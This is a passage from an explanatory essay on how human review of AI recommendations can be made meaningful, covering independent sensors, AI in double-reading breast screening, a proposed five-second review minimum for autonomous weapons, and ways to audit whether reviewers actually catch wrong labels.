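Talbert describes a military training exercise in which AI monitored hotel cameras. A man in a simple disguise left through a side exit with his head lowered, and the software moved that camera's feed down its list. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised his walk, but only after another sensor suggested that he had left. Talbert argues that military doctrine should specify when software must present alternative targets or competing explanations instead of a single recommendation.

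### Adding independent evidence

The extra sensor in the hotel exercise helped because it could be right when the camera software was wrong. Suppose a different sensor with the same hit and false alarm rates checks every item flagged by the machine that screened 100,000 items. If the two make their errors independently, a second alarm raises the probability of a threat from 1.9 to 27 percent. Running the same software on the same image again would leave it at 1.9 percent. But requiring both alarms lowers the hit rate from 95 to 90 percent. A new image from another angle would usually help more than rerunning the software on the same image but less than an independent sensor, because it can separate overlapping objects but won't help with an object that the software has never learned to recognise.

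Two people, or a person and a machine, can also judge the same item separately. Some breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of the two. The number of independent human readings halved and detection stayed about the same, but 38 percent more cases needed arbitration, which offset some of the work saved on reading.

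The paper's own study used a different arrangement, in which a second reader reviewed a first reading by either AI or a radiologist. Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading when it came from the AI rather than a radiologist. They may have been more sceptical of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0 percent when a radiologist did, because the AI raised more false alarms.

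In the three experiments reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, whether the opinion came from a peer or another AI. When people could choose whether to ask for a peer's opinion, they sometimes avoided wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice.

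Talbert recommends that one person find the target and another authorise the attack. The second person provides an independent check only if she examines the evidence herself, preferably before seeing the label or her colleague's verdict. Her decision must then reach whoever acts on the alarm. At Kenwood High School, the principal overlooked the cancellation.

### A minimum time for review

In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the US Congress require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

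Some evidence suggests that more time helps. Swaroop's participants followed bad advice less often when they had no timer. *From Evidence to Decision* describes another design that made people wait 30 seconds before the AI's answer appeared, and Fogliato and colleagues write that measures of this kind have improved performance and reduced reliance on AI. But those delays gave people time to think before they saw the answer, whereas ARI's five seconds would mostly come after the software had recommended a target.

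There is little evidence for five seconds in particular. ARI relies partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars take in a traffic scene. It concludes that people understand very little in under three seconds and gain little after about seven. It also argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator can't process and override a recommendation, which suggests that five seconds is too short. ARI describes five seconds as a minimum and says operators also need training and a display that shows the basis for the recommendation.

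A five-second minimum would probably not have prevented the mistakes described in the last section. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name would have met it, and planners put the Minab school on the target list before the war began. ARI says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British board of inquiry put the time at about a minute. The proposal would also probably exempt defensive systems like Patriot.

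The exemption addresses the serious objection that the delay could kill the people an air-defence crew is trying to protect. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. Talbert accepts that machines may have to act faster than people against missiles and drone swarms.

A delay is more likely to save lives when fewer of the suspected missiles are real. Suppose the software labels 100 objects as missiles, and a delay gives each real missile an extra 10 percent chance of getting through but lets the crew identify half of the aircraft mislabeled as missiles. If 90 of the objects are missiles, the delay lets nine more through and spares five aircraft. If only 20 are missiles, it lets two more through and spares 40 aircraft. A fixed delay can't suit both situations, but commanders could decide in advance when to leave a system in automatic mode.

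Delay is much easier to justify for a strike planned days ahead, but a five-second delay would then make almost no difference. Requiring the reviewer to open a recent image would be more useful. Talbert would also have the decision-maker state in one sentence why the target qualifies, though he admits that people under pressure can go through such steps without thinking.

### How to audit confirmation

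The share of labels that reviewers approve is the easiest figure to collect, but on its own it doesn't measure how well they check. If 90 percent of a system's labels are right, a perfect reviewer approves 90 percent of them, and so does one who rejects one in ten at random without looking.

To tell the two reviewers apart, an organisation needs cases whose answers it already knows. It can then count how many wrong labels each reviewer catches and how many right ones she overrules. The perfect reviewer catches all the wrong labels and overrules none of the right ones, while the reviewer who never looks overrules 10 percent of each. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance in a way that matches this test, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

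By that standard, a human check can add very little. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants accepted 81.6 percent of the AI's correct recommendations, but in one condition they also accepted about 71 percent of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 66.1 percent, almost the same as the AI's 66.7 percent.

An audit is more informative if reviewers record their own judgment before they see the label. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four possible outcomes when the person and the machine disagree and one of them is right:

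| | Reviewer keeps her answer | Reviewer switches |
|---|---|---|
| She was right, the label is wrong | Resists a wrong label | Follows a wrong label |
| She was wrong, the label is right | Refuses a right label | Accepts a correction |

If an operator's first judgment matches the machine's, her final answer doesn't reveal whether she relied on the machine. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that first judgments make it possible to compare the actual result with an ideal combination of the operator's and the machine's answers.

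Test cases should reach reviewers through the ordinary queue. They should include false alarms, real threats and, if reviewers see unmarked items, threats the machine has missed. If the machine clears items on its own, test threats must pass through it too. As with threat image projection, the cases must look real, and staff must be able to stop a test alarm before anyone calls the police or launches an attack.

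A small audit gives only a very rough estimate of how often reviewers catch wrong labels. If they catch 15 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 53 to 89 percent. If they catch 150 of 200, the range narrows to between 69 and 80 percent. But test cases must be rare, or reviewers may become more watchful than usual. If one item in 200 is a test and a reviewer handles 400 items a shift, she needs 100 shifts to complete 200 tests.

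An organisation will get an answer sooner if it pools results from several reviewers, but it should also keep individual records. Swaroop and colleagues could use people's behaviour in the first half of a session to predict who would follow more bad advice in the second half. The half of participants who followed less bad advice outperformed both the AI alone and people working without it, while the other half generally did not outperform the AI.

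Time per decision helps explain these rates. Auditors should look at the whole spread of times, not just the average, because a few long reviews can hide many two-second ones. A two-second approval is good evidence that nobody examined the underlying file, but a long one may only mean that the reviewer was interrupted, so the log should also record what the reviewer opened. If reviewers catch fewer wrong labels when they decide quickly, more time might help, but the cases they spend longer on may also differ in difficulty. The organisation can test this by giving reviewers extra time on a random selection of test cases and comparing how many wrong labels they catch, and how many right ones they overrule, with and without the extra time.
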